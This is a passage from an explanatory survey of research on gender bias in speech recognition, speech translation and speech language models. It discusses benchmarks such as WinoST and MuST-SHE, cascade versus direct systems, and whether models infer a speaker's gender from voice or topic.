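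Earlier studies that found better recognition of women, including a 2020 study of commercial systems by Koenecke and colleagues, attributed it partly to men speaking more informally and hesitating and restarting more often. These habits could cause errors in both a recogniser's acoustic model and its language model. A hesitation can make the sounds less clear, and a restart such as "can't see- send" is also an improbable sequence of words, which a language model may replace with a more probable one.

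Attanasio and colleagues tested several such explanations. They found that pitch, loudness and speaking rate often differed between women and men, but these differences seldom accompanied differences in accuracy. They then counted parts of speech and names in the reference transcripts, and calculated the share of words that carried most of the content. These features explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in error rates on average. This is some evidence that different kinds of words don't account for the different error rates of women and men. It is weaker evidence about the language model, because these counts don't measure the probability a language model would assign to the words.

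Attanasio and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify a speaker's gender from the output of Whisper's encoder on Common Voice. The easier this was in a language, the more the accuracy gap shifted in women's favour, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 19 languages. This correlation does not show what causes the gaps. The classifiers' success does mean that Whisper's decoder receives some information about the speaker's gender. When transcribing French, the decoder could in principle use this information to choose between *je suis arrivé* and *je suis arrivée*, but the study did not test whether it does.

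## Translating words about other people

Translation gives the language model more influence over gendered words than transcription does. Even a clear recording of "nurse" doesn't indicate whether the Spanish should be *el enfermero* or *la enfermera*, so the system has to infer the nurse's gender from another word, usually a pronoun. If it fails to connect that word to the nurse, it uses whichever form the language model rates as more probable.

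### One sentence through two kinds of system

WinoST includes the sentence "The construction worker asked the nurse for an examination because she was injured". Injured people ask nurses for examinations, so "she" is the construction worker, and a correct Spanish translation begins with *La trabajadora*. The direct system that Costa-jussà and colleagues tested began with the masculine *El trabajador* and ended with *estaba herida*, "was injured" with a feminine ending. This makes the nurse, *la enfermera*, the only woman in the sentence, so a Spanish reader would conclude that the nurse was hurt.

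In a cascade, the recogniser must first transcribe "she" correctly. It should rarely get this wrong in clean recordings, since even Costa-jussà and colleagues' weak recogniser got nearly every pronoun right. The translator must then link "she" to the worker rather than the nurse. Both readings are grammatical, so choosing between them requires knowledge about injuries and examinations.

Word order makes the link between "worker" and "she" harder to use. The translator must output *El* or *La* as the first word of the Spanish, but "she" is the eleventh word of the English. An encoder-decoder translator processes the whole English sentence before it writes anything, so its encoder can connect "worker" with "she". A decoder-only LLM's representation of "worker" cannot include a pronoun that comes later, so the model has to retrieve the pronoun when it writes the Spanish. In both designs, the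 evidence from "she" must outweigh the association between construction workers and men.

A direct system must make the same link without a transcript. Its encoder must preserve "she", one short syllable near the end of the recording, clearly enough for the decoder to use it at the start of the translation. A wrong *El trabajador* could mean the system missed the pronoun, linked it to the nurse, or linked it correctly and still produced the masculine. The feminine *herida* suggests that the system detected "she", although the nearby *enfermera* could also have caused that ending.

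Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, found a similar mismatch in text translation. Given a sentence about a baker whom a janitor dislikes "because she always messes up the kitchen", Google Translate used the masculine *el panadero* for the baker but correctly translated the pronoun as *ella*. When the researchers changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", it produced *la panadera bonita*. The stereotyped adjective changed the noun's gender, which the pronoun had not done. Adding "pretty" for women and "handsome" for men throughout the test set raised Google Translate's Spanish accuracy from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent.

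### How the gaps are calculated

Stanovsky and colleagues created the written test set WinoMT and an automatic scoring method that researchers also use for WinoST. One program matches the English noun to its translation, and another identifies the translated noun's grammatical gender. The method scores only the noun for the person the pronoun refers to, so the translation with *El trabajador* and *herida* counts as wrong even though *herida* is feminine. In a check on samples from every system and language, the programs' judgements matched those of native speakers 87 per cent of the time, while the native speakers agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time.

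Accuracy is the share of people whose gender the translation preserved. Two further measures describe how the errors are distributed:

- ΔG is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. F1 combines recall (for women, the share of women whom the system translated as women) with precision (the share of people translated as women who really were women).
- ΔS is the accuracy on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones. Stanovsky and colleagues calculated it from F1 scores instead, so values from different papers may not match exactly.

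Three invented systems show why both gaps are needed. Suppose half the people in a test are women, and half of each gender have a job that matches the stereotype.

| Invented system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the masculine | 50 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Picks a gender at random | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A masculine default raises ΔG and stereotyping raises ΔS, but accuracy is the same in every row. The last row shows that a system can have no gap and still be useless.

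### Early results from a direct system

Costa-jussà and colleagues published these results for their direct system, which they had trained on TED talks:

| Translation from English into | Accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 51.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 45.2 | 25.7 | 12.3 |
| French | 43.2 | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Italian | 37.3 | 23.6 | 5.6 |

(The paper's discussion gives 25.7 as the stereotype gap for Spanish, but its table of results shows that this is ΔG.)

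The Italian system defaulted strongly to the masculine and had only a modest stereotype gap. In French, the two effects were about equal. The German system treated everyone almost alike, but it got the gender wrong about half the time. Costa-jussà and colleagues report that the Spanish system always translated nurses as female, although one of their examples has the masculine *el enfermero*.

An accuracy of 37.3 per cent looks worse than guessing, partly because of the scoring. The scoring program counts a translation as an error if it cannot find a gender, which happens often when a system translates badly. The test set also has 240 sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun, about 6 per cent of the total. Published scores for Italian add up only if all of these count as errors, so even a perfect Italian system could not score above about 94 per cent.

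### Changing one half of a cascade

The much larger comparison by Papi and colleagues provides the best evidence about where these errors come from. They combined each of four recognisers with each of three text models and ran all twelve cascades on WinoST. The text models were two general-purpose LLMs, Aya Expanse and Gemma3, and Tower+, an LLM specialised for translation.

They report the gap in relative terms, as 100 × (male F1 − female F1) / male F1, so their figures are not comparable with those above. If a system had an F1 score of 60 for men and 45 for women, ΔG would be 15 points but the relative gap would be 25 per cent. The table gives the relative gap, averaged over German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese. A negative number means the system did better on women.

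| Recogniser | with Aya | with Gemma3 | with Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 17.8 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| Seamless | 19.0 | 26.5 | −3.1 |
| Canary | 17.7 | 25.7 | −4.0 |
| OWSM | 18.9 | 25.2 | −4.2 |

Replacing the recogniser changed the gap by at most 1.3 points, while replacing the text model changed it by as much as 30. The four recognisers have different designs and training data, so the gap would have varied more between them if they had caused much of it. Papi and colleagues conclude that the bias comes mainly from the part that generates text.

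The results for OWSM strengthen this case. Its gap was 51.6 when it translated by itself, but the gap disappeared when it only transcribed and Tower+ translated.

WinoST's clear recordings may help explain this result. All four recognisers probably wrote nearly the same sentences, so each text model received nearly the same input, twelve or thirteen words at a time, whichever recogniser it was paired with. The table cannot show whether the recogniser would matter in a noisy room, where it might miss the pronoun. Averaging over five languages could also hide differences between them. A gap of −4, for example, might combine a masculine preference in one language with a feminine preference in another.

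An earlier study, *Listen and Speak Fairly* (2024), supports the same conclusion. It paired Whisper with eight text models on part of WinoST. For Spanish, ΔG ranged from 4.4 points with GPT-4o to 27.4 with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

### Why one text model differs from another

Tower+'s developers started with Gemma 2, an earlier model in the same family as Gemma3, and trained it further on multilingual text and on translation. Gemma3 had the largest gap of the three, and the additional training is a likely reason for the difference between it and Tower+, but Papi and colleagues did not test Gemma 2.

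In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied an older Tower family at each stage of training, starting with Llama 2, using written English sentences and Italian translations. TowerBase is Llama 2 after more training on text, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks and good responses.

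A model that relies on stereotypes can still be right by chance, so Manna and colleagues also compared pairs of sentences that differed only in using "he" or "she". A model got credit for a pair only if it translated both sentences correctly. They then replaced the pronouns with "they" to see which gender each model chose without a gender cue. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Men correct | Women correct | Pairs correct | Masculine choices after "they" |
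|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |

More translation text made almost no difference. Instruction tuning more than doubled accuracy for women and made the models much more responsive to the pronoun, but it somewhat lowered accuracy for men. TowerInstruct still failed at least one sentence in almost two thirds of the pairs.

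The researchers also measured how much attention the models gave to "she" or "her" while writing the Italian noun. In one of the most responsive attention components, the weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The weight stayed at 0.04 or below while the models wrote the noun for the other person in the sentence. TowerBase therefore seems to have identified the right pronoun more readily than Llama 2, but without the pronoun changing the translation. This evidence is only suggestive, because the measurement covers only pairs that the models got right and, as Manna and colleagues acknowledge, attention weights are not evidence of cause.

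If the same holds for Tower+, its small gap on WinoST comes from how its developers tuned it and not from less biased text. Another possibility is that Tower+ learned the pattern of WinoMT's sentences without getting better at others. WinoMT has been public since 2019, and Stanovsky and colleagues warned that a system could easily overfit to it in this way.

### Systems without a separate translator

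Papi and colleagues also tested direct systems and speech LLMs, which don't use a separate text model that receives only a transcript. The relative gaps varied even more among these systems than among the cascades.

| System | Part that writes the translation | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Phi-4-Mini, an LLM | 65.8 |
| OWSM | The encoder itself | 51.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B, an LLM | 48.1 |
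| Seamless | Decoder from a text translation system | 30.9 |
| Spire | Tower, an LLM | 14.5 |
| DeSTA2 | Llama 3, an LLM | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3-30B-A3B, an LLM | 12.2 |
| Canary | Decoder without an LLM | 8.6 |
| Voxtral | Mistral Small 3.1, an LLM | 8.6 |

Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral both use Whisper's encoder, yet their gaps are 48.1 and 8.6. The encoder alone cannot explain this difference. Their text models might, but Voxtral is also more than three times as large and had different training. The table therefore has no comparison that isolates the text model's effect as cleanly as the comparison of cascades does.

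OWSM complicates the claim that gender bias comes from the language model. Papi and colleagues used a CTC version, which has no decoder that builds on the words already written. It still had one of the largest gaps, though it was also by far the weakest translator of the group, which may have made the gap larger. Its encoder must have learned which forms of Spanish or Italian nouns are likely from the translations in its training data. Removing the component usually called the language model would not remove what the encoder learned. Canary shows that a system can have a small gap without an LLM.

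Papi and colleagues also calculated a relative stereotype gap. Across the systems, its correlation with the gap between men and women was 0.54, so each accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation in the other. Systems with a strong masculine default tended to stereotype more, but many showed one of these biases much more than the other. The twelve cascades share three text models, so the correlation is based on fewer independent cases than the number of systems suggests.

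Most of these systems translated male and female speakers about equally well overall. On FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud by many people, nearly all the relative gaps were between 0.9 per cent in men's favour and 2.4 per cent in women's. Only OWSM had larger gaps, of 8.5 and 9.6 per cent in men's favour.

### The same text model with and without speech training

A fairer test of the text model's role compares a speech LLM with a cascade that uses the same LLM. Papi and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen3-Omni, but measured only general translation quality. *Listen and Speak Fairly* made it for gender, using four older speech LLMs. In each row below, the first figure is for a cascade of Whisper and the original text model, and the second is for the speech LLM built from that model. The figures are in points, averaged over German, Spanish, French and Italian.

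| Text model → speech LLM | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B → SALMONN 7B | 10.4 → 36.2 | 8.6 → 3.9 |
| Vicuna 13B → SALMONN 13B | 15.4 → 28.5 | 13.5 → 9.4 |
| Qwen 7B → Qwen-Audio | 16.8 → 23.9 | 11.6 → 7.3 |
| Llama 2 7B → WavLLM | 21.2 → 30.9 | 9.7 → 7.0 |

ΔG rose between the original text model and the speech LLM in all sixteen combinations of model and language, and ΔS fell in all but one (WavLLM in German), so the text model did not determine the speech LLM's bias. Training on speech made these models less likely to follow stereotypes and more likely to use the masculine for everybody.

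*Listen and Speak Fairly* suggests that masculine words are more common in the data that developers use to train LLMs on speech. In that case, the bias still comes from expectations about text, but the model acquired some of them during speech training rather than from its original training text. Alternatively, the speech LLMs may have recognized the pronoun in the audio less reliably than Whisper did, and used the masculine when they had no cue. Giving the trained speech LLMs the written sentences would help separate these explanations, because a gap that persisted could not come from mishearing.

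The study's coreference test is inconclusive. The researchers asked each model which person a pronoun in the recording referred to. Qwen-Audio did better than its original text model, while SALMONN 13B and WavLLM did somewhat worse than theirs, and SALMONN 7B was rarely right. But the written question included the pronoun, so a model could answer it without detecting "she" in the audio.

WinoST uses a single female voice, which is a further weakness when testing speech LLMs. In a speech LLM, unlike in a cascade's translator, the speaker's voice might influence the gender given to the people she mentions. That would push the translations towards the feminine and make a masculine default look weaker than it is. Phi-4-Multimodal's gap of 65.8 per cent might then be even larger with a male speaker. Recording the sentences again in several male and female voices would show whether a speaker's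 voice affects the translation of words about other people.

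## Translating words about the speaker

A pronoun such as "she" can show that a nurse is a woman, but "I am a student" contains no word that shows the speaker's gender. Italian uses *studente* for a man and *studentessa* for a woman, and the only clue to which is correct is the speaker's voice. Sentences like this therefore let researchers compare the influence of the language model with that of the voice, without a pronoun affecting the result.

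### MuST-SHE and the first results

MuST-SHE, the test set from Bentivogli and colleagues, has 560 Italian and 612 French examples in which only the voice indicates the correct gender. A Spanish part came later. Linguists gave each example a second, deliberately wrong translation in which every gender-marked word has the opposite gender, so *sono nata e cresciuta* has the counterpart *sono nato e cresciuto*. A program searches the system's output for each of these words in either form. Gender accuracy is the share of correct forms among the words it finds. If a system translates "amazed" with an adjective in neither version, the program skips it.

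Bentivogli and colleagues compared a direct system, a cascade, and a cascade whose translation model also received a tag for the speaker's gender. The table gives each system's gender accuracy in per cent, calculated from their counts.

| System | Italian: women / men | French: women / men |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 31.5 / 76.9 | 35.2 / 79.1 |
| Direct system | 49.5 / 87.2 | 46.3 / 86.2 |
| Cascade with gender tag | 80.5 / 94.4 | 88.5 / 92.8 |

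A system that always wrote the masculine would score 100 per cent for men, so it is more informative to compare how often a system uses feminine forms for women and for men. In Italian, the direct system used feminine forms for 49.5 per cent of women's words and 12.8 per cent of men's, a difference of 37 points. The cascade's translator never received the voice, so its difference of 8 points must come from the wording of the talks or from chance. Most of the direct system's larger difference probably came from the voice, though the system still made half of the women's words masculine.

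### Training text and internal preference

To find out where the masculine forms come from, Conti and colleagues chose systems whose training data they could count. They used one Transformer that translates English into Spanish, French and Italian, and three Conformers, one for each language, whose encoders combine attention with a mechanism that processes neighbouring slices of sound. All four learned speech translation from MuST-C, a public collection of translated TED talks. In *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) labelled the MuST-C speakers by the pronouns in their TED profiles and counted 1,569 talks by men and 725 by women.

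Conti and colleagues took the gendered words that each system had produced about the speakers in MuST-SHE, between 309 and 453 for each system and language, and calculated two quantities:

masculine prevalence = N(masculine) / [N(masculine) + N(feminine)]

masculine preference = p(masculine) / [p(masculine) + p(feminine)]

N is the number of times a form such as *diventato* occurs in the training translations, and p is the probability the system gives that form at the relevant point in its output. The preference was calculated once with the audio and once with the encoder's output replaced by zeros. The second calculation gives an estimate of the internal language model.

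In the training text, masculine prevalence averaged between 0.68 and 0.71 for the Transformer's words, depending on the language, and was almost the same for the Conformers' words. The internal language model's average masculine preference was 0.74 to 0.81 for the Transformer (an appendix lists the lowest figure, for Italian, as 0.73) and 0.63 to 0.64 for the Conformers. By this comparison, the Transformer amplified the skew in the training text and the Conformers slightly reduced it, although both kinds of model learned from the same talks.

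The comparison is rough because the word count for *diventato* includes sentences about other men and about things whose Italian noun is masculine, while the average probability applies to sentences in which speakers talk about themselves. If 76 per cent of the gendered words that speakers used about themselves in the training data were masculine, an internal preference of 0.76 would match the data. Men gave 68 per cent of the talks, so the true share of masculine words may not be far from the overall counts, but Conti and colleagues did not measure it.

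Words already written also influence the internal model. After *nata*, for example, the feminine *cresciuta* is more likely even without any sound. This probably helps explain why the Transformer's internal preference for the masculine was only 0.58 to 0.71 where the full system wrote a feminine word, but 0.85 to 0.88 where it wrote a masculine one. Some of what the test attributes to the language model may therefore come from an earlier word that the system chose based on the voice.

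Conti and colleagues also checked whether the systems used whichever form of each word was more common in training, and found that the Transformer did not. Across the three languages, the masculine was the more common form for 1,043 of its 1,152 words, and the Transformer made 42 per cent of these feminine. It made 53 per cent feminine among the 109 words whose feminine form was more common. The training counts for individual words thus made only a modest difference, and the internal model seems to have learned a general lean towards the masculine.

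### A stronger bias with better results

A system with a weaker masculine preference might be expected to misgender fewer women. The results were the reverse.

| | Transformer | Conformers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal masculine preference | 0.74–0.81 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Correlation between internal and full preference | 0.38–0.47 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Gender accuracy for women (%) | 77.1–80.6 | 39.2–49.8 |
| Gender accuracy for men (%) | 91.4–94.4 | 72.5–76.7 |

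Under the decision rule, a strong acoustic term can outweigh the internal preference, as it did in the *diventata* example from the Transformer. The masculine *diventato* had a prevalence of only 0.57 in the training data and an internal preference of 0.85, but with the audio, the preference for *diventata* was 0.99. Overall, the internal model had favoured the masculine for 370 of the 501 feminine words the Transformer wrote.

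The Conformers' output followed their internal models more closely, but this may be because they got little information about gender from the voice, not because they gave text more weight. If the acoustic term is close to zero, the total will follow the internal model's preference whatever its weight. Their errors fit this explanation, since they made about a quarter of men's words feminine, which a masculine default strong enough to override the voice would not do. They used feminine forms only 16 to 22 points more often for women than for men, compared with about 70 points for the Transformer. The preference for masculine forms comes from text, but how often it determines the output depends heavily on how much information the decoder gets from the voice.

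The experiment doesn't show that the type of encoder caused the difference, because the Transformer also learned several languages at once and a different team trained it. Varying one factor at a time would require training new systems.

### Which parts of the recording matter

Conti and colleagues then looked for the parts of the recording that had made a word masculine or feminine, using a method from a companion paper, *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025). The method starts with the spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a recording has at each frequency over time. A program divides the spectrogram into regions, blanks out a random selection of them, runs the system again and records how the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms change. After many repetitions, the program scores each region by its average effect on the choice of gender.

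The score is the fall in the system's preference for the form it originally chose:

score = p(chosen) / [p(chosen) + p(other)] − p̃(chosen) / [p̃(chosen) + p̃(other)]

Here p̃ is the probability after blanking. An invented example shows why the formula needs ratios. Suppose the system gives *diventata* a probability of 0.60 and *diventato* 0.01, and that blanking the sound of "become" halves both. The feminine form is still 60 times as probable as the masculine, so the score is correctly zero. An older formula, which subtracts the change in one probability from the change in the other, would give 0.295 and wrongly mark the region as important for gender. On French translations, maps made with the older formula had a correlation of 0.93 with maps that ignored the alternative form, compared with 0.33 for the new formula.

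To test the maps, the researchers blanked out the highest-scoring regions and checked whether the word changed gender. In the *diventata* example, removing the top 2 per cent was enough to produce *diventato*. Removing up to 20 per cent changed the gender of 37 to 47 per cent of the words, depending on the system and language. Conti and colleagues based their main findings on these words because the test had shown that the highlighted sound affected their gender. More than half of the words did not change gender, so the findings may not apply to them.

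Earlier researchers had assumed that systems rely on pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate and is usually higher in women. In the maps, the highest scores were between 350 and 2,500 hertz, the range of the first two formants, rather than between 80 and 350 hertz, where pitch lies. Formants are frequencies that the throat and mouth strengthen. They distinguish vowels and also tend to be higher in women's voices. The peaks in the maps were also higher in frequency for feminine words. One was at roughly 800–1,100 hertz for feminine words and 500–900 hertz for masculine ones.

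Pitch may still matter, because the blanked regions included part of the pitch range in 99.9 per cent of the Transformer's flipped examples. A voice also produces overtones at multiples of its basic frequency, so the formant range contains some information about pitch too. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on the lowest frequencies alone than against any use of pitch.

"I" was the most important word more often than any other word. In the Transformer's flipped examples, "I" had the highest score in 36 to 46 per cent of cases, and a word from the wider group that includes "I", "I'm", "my" and "myself" had it in 43 to 54 per cent. These figures were about ten percentage points lower across all examples, flipped or not. Neighbouring words such as "was" and "when" also ranked high, probably because the software that located each word in the recording was slightly inaccurate.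 For the Conformers, words referring to the speaker had the highest score in only 15 to 20 per cent of flipped examples.

Conti and colleagues interpret this as a form of coreference, in which the system links "student" to "I", as a translator of written text might link it to "she", and infers the gender from the voice saying "I". This would explain why the Transformer, which used words like "I" more, also got more genders right. Alternatively, "I" may simply be a good sample of the voice, because it is a clear, open vowel that often comes near the start of an English sentence. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by splicing a man's "I" into a woman's sentence, then doing the same with another word of similar sound and position.

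Blanking flipped feminine words much more often than masculine ones. For the Transformer, it changed 61 per cent of feminine words and 19 per cent of masculine words in Spanish, 67 and 25 per cent in French, and 52 and 21 per cent in Italian. The Conformers showed a smaller difference in the same direction. A masculine default would produce this asymmetry, because a system without the speaker's voice would fall back on its internal preference for the masculine, changing feminine words and leaving masculine ones as they were. Of the results from these systems, this comes closest to an experimental test of what the language model does when the acoustic evidence is missing.

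### Systems that lose the voice

The Transformer is a small system trained only on TED talks. Newer systems translate better but are often worse at using the speaker's voice. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer with ZeroSwot and Meta's SeamlessM4T, which both connect a speech encoder to a text translation model. In both, an adapter compresses the encoder's output and converts it into a form the text model can use.

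The researchers trained a classifier to identify the speaker's gender from the vectors that each system passes to its translation part. If the classifier fails, the vectors probably no longer contain that information. Guessing would score about 50. The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian. COMET is an automatic measure of translation quality.

| System | Classifier's score (F1) | Gender accuracy: women / men (%) | Quality (COMET) |
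|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 94.6 | 78.5 / 92.3 | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7 / 74.9 | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3 / 90.3 | 80.4 |

Much of the loss happened in the adapters. The classifier scored 89.6 before ZeroSwot's adapter and 68.5 before SeamlessM4T's. ZeroSwot's developers trained its speech components to imitate the vectors that a text model computes from written words. Text contains no information about the speaker's voice, so this training may well discourage the adapter from preserving it, but Fucci and colleagues did not determine the cause.

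Across the nine combinations of system and language, the classifier's score accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in overall gender accuracy. But the nine points come from only three systems, so other differences between the systems could have produced a similar fit. Overall accuracy also doesn't show what each system does when it lacks information about the speaker's voice. SeamlessM4T wrote mostly masculine forms, using feminine ones for 14 per cent of women's words and 10 per cent of men's. ZeroSwot was more balanced. The systems make errors because they lose information about the voice, and biases in the part that writes the text determine which gender those errors favour.

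Even the Transformer's translations did not always match the gender that the classifier detected in the encoder's output. In 104 cases, the classifier correctly identified a woman but the translation was masculine. The opposite mismatch, a correctly identified man and a feminine translation, occurred 10 times. One woman described herself as "a researcher, a professor and a new parent", and the Italian translation called her a *ricercatrice*, which is feminine, and then a *professore*, which is masculine. Another woman said she had been a goalkeeper, and the French translation used the masculine *un gardien*. In these examples, stereotypes about particular jobs seem to have overridden the information in the voice, though Fucci and colleagues chose the examples by hand. Other examples look like failures to work out whom an adjective described. The decoder may also have been unable to use the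 gender information, since the classifier's success proves only that the information was present.

Large systems have another source of masculine forms. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested NVIDIA's Canary, SeamlessM4T and a Microsoft system trained on about 75,000 hours of speech. Canary got 10.8 per cent of words about women speakers right in Spanish. SeamlessM4T got 2.5 per cent right in Spanish and 14.7 per cent in Italian, and the Microsoft system got 10.1 per cent right in Spanish and 8.8 per cent in Italian. All the scores for men were above 94 per cent.

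Developers usually create training data on this scale by translating English transcripts with a text system. That system never receives the voice and mostly uses masculine forms, so the speech system learns from thousands of examples that pair a woman's voice with *cansado*. A direct system can therefore pick up a text model's bias without containing that model. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned their system on translations that GPT-4 had corrected to match the speaker, it learned to use gender cues already present in the voice, and its accuracy for women rose to 87.1 per cent in Spanish and 84.7 per cent in Italian.

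None of these results comes from a speech LLM. Papi and colleagues tested six, but not on words about the speaker, and their general quality scores for male and female speakers can easily miss a wrong gender. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested automatic quality measures on 1,612 pairs of translations from MuST-SHE, one with the speaker's correct gender and one with the wrong gender. COMETKiwi, a widely used measure that works from text, scored the correct one higher in 55 to 62 per cent of cases, when guessing would give 50. BLASER, which processes the recording itself, did so in about 52 per cent. A system could therefore get near-equal quality scores for men and women even if it used masculine forms such as *studente* for nearly every woman.

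### When the voice is the wrong clue

So far, a higher score on MuST-SHE has counted as an improvement. Gaido and colleagues object that relying on the voice is unsuitable for some users, including transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. In *Beyond the binary*, Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) go further and argue that nobody can accurately determine a person's gender from their voice, and that software for "recognising" gender in fact assigns it. Testosterone during puberty, for example, usually lowers the voice, and it affects most men who are not transgender, some trans women and many non-binary people. Sanchez and colleagues reviewed 107 speech research papers on sex or gender and found that 92 treated it as binary.

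MuST-SHE cannot measure this problem directly, because all its speakers have voices that match the usual expectations for their gender. In their 2023 paper on controlling gender in translation, Fucci and colleagues simulated the problem by treating the deliberately wrong translations as the right ones. Their basic system then produced the required masculine form for 51 per cent of words when the voice was female, and the required feminine form for 26 per cent when it was male. These are the system's ordinary error rates, since no speakers whose voices differ from those expectations took part.

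By the same arithmetic, the objection becomes more pressing as systems improve. The Transformer used feminine forms for women 77 to 81 per cent of the time, but it would use them only 6 to 9 per cent of the time for a woman whose voice it treated like those of the men in MuST-SHE. A system that matched gender to voice perfectly would score 100 per cent on the test but misgender her every time.

Systems that make little use of the voice can still be biased. SeamlessM4T and Canary, for example, misgender most women. Conti and colleagues do not recommend that systems infer gender from the voice, and suggest that the best approach depends on the situation and on what the user wants. In a lecture or a talk, the speaker's gender is often known in advance, so a system can use that information instead of guessing. Bansal and colleagues built a version of their system with a setting for masculine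 or feminine forms. It produced the chosen form 87.5 to 90.2 per cent of the time, whatever the speaker's voice.

That setting still has only two values, as do the labels in MuST-SHE. Gaido and colleagues found very few speakers in MuST-C whose profiles use "they", and left them out of the training data. The human translators had not used gender-neutral forms for these speakers.

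## When a speech model infers the speaker's gender from the topic

People also use speech LLMs to summarise recordings and to describe the person speaking. A summary normally refers to the speaker in the third person, so the model has to choose a pronoun that isn't in the recording. If a man talks about working in a nursery, his voice is one cue to his gender and the topic is another, which the model may associate with women. GPT-4o had only the topic as a cue when it wrote that a hunter "found himself" in a confrontation, but a speech LLM also receives the voice.

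The topic is some evidence of the speaker's gender. Most nursery workers are women, so "she" would usually be right if a recording revealed nothing about the voice. But a clear voice is much stronger evidence, and under the decision rule it should easily outweigh the topic.

### Crossing voice with topic

In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a speech model infers the speaker's gender from the topic. They used a language model to write first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine topics in English, Spanish and Mandarin. No word in the passages reveals the speaker's gender, which in Spanish meant avoiding adjectives such as *cansado* and *cansada* ("tired"). The researchers kept ten passages for each language and kind of topic, using other language models' ratings to pick strongly stereotyped ones. The passages are about 65 words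 long in English, 80 words in Spanish and 110 characters in Mandarin. Speech synthesis software read each of the 90 passages in a male voice and a female voice, producing 180 recordings.

A synthetic voice might sound more feminine when reading about a feminine topic, so the researchers checked the recordings first. Two programs that classify voices by gender assigned the intended gender to every recording. Neither pitch nor a combined measure of how feminine the voice sounded differed significantly between topics. In Spanish, one program's scores varied with the topic, but by no more than 0.007 on a scale where the male and female voices were about 13 apart.

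Liu and colleagues gave the recordings to two commercial models, OpenAI's gpt-audio (the GPT-4o audio model) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Live, and three open models, GLM-4-Voice, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio 2. In one prompt, they told the model to listen to the voice and say whether it sounded like a man or a woman. In another, they asked for a one-sentence summary that used "he" or "she".

The researchers also tested whether the models' spoken replies sounded more feminine after feminine topics, and found no reliable change. The three open models could not have shown one, because each has a single built-in voice. An audit that checked only how a model sounds would therefore miss any bias in what it says about the speaker.

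### Answers to a direct question

The table shows the percentage of the time each model named the wrong gender, counting the gender of the synthetic voice as correct. A clash is a male voice paired with a feminine topic or a female voice paired with a masculine one. Each clash figure is based on at most 20 recordings.

| Model | Voice and topic agree | Neutral topic | Clash: English | Clash: Spanish | Clash: Mandarin | Odds ratio |
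|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 | 24.3 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 | 1.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 3.3 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 3.4 |

Across the three languages combined, gpt-audio was wrong in 90 per cent of cases where the speaker's voice and the topic suggested different genders, compared with 2 per cent where they agreed.

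The odds ratios come from a statistical model with the same form as the decision rule:

log-odds of "female" = a + b × voice + c × topic

The topic counts as 0 if it is masculine, 1 if neutral and 2 if feminine. For the same voice, each step towards a feminine topic multiplies the odds of the answer "female" by the odds ratio, e^c. Suppose a model calls a man "female" 10 per cent of the time when he talks about a neutral topic, which is odds of 1:9. For a feminine topic, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise this to 16 per cent, and an odds ratio of 24 would raise it to 73 per cent.

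A high odds ratio doesn't mean that the topic usually wins, because the voice has an effect of its own. Gemini had a slightly higher odds ratio than gpt-audio but made fewer than half as many errors in clashes. The difference lies in how well the two models used the voice. On neutral topics, gpt-audio was wrong 29 per cent of the time, and multiplying those odds by 21.9 gives an error rate of 90 per cent in clashes, the same as the observed rate. Gemini was wrong only 3 per cent of the time on neutral topics, and the same calculation gives 43 per cent, close to its average of 42. (The calculation overestimates the errors of Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio 2.)

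### Does every model follow the topic?

When the three languages are pooled, a more feminine topic made all five models more likely to answer "female", though in Kimi-Audio the effect comes from Mandarin alone. The results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that "every model decides the speaker's gender from the content, not the voice". Only gpt-audio fits that description well. A model that used only the topic would be wrong in every clash between topic and voice, but Kimi-Audio made no errors in English or Spanish clashes. Of the fifteen combinations of model and language, seven had error rates above 50 per cent in clashes, two were at exactly 50 and six were lower.

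It is unclear why Kimi-Audio did so much worse in Mandarin. Liu and colleagues point to the spoken pronoun *tā*, which can mean "he" or "she", but the one-word answers in this test, *nán* ("male") and *nǚ* ("female"), sound quite different.

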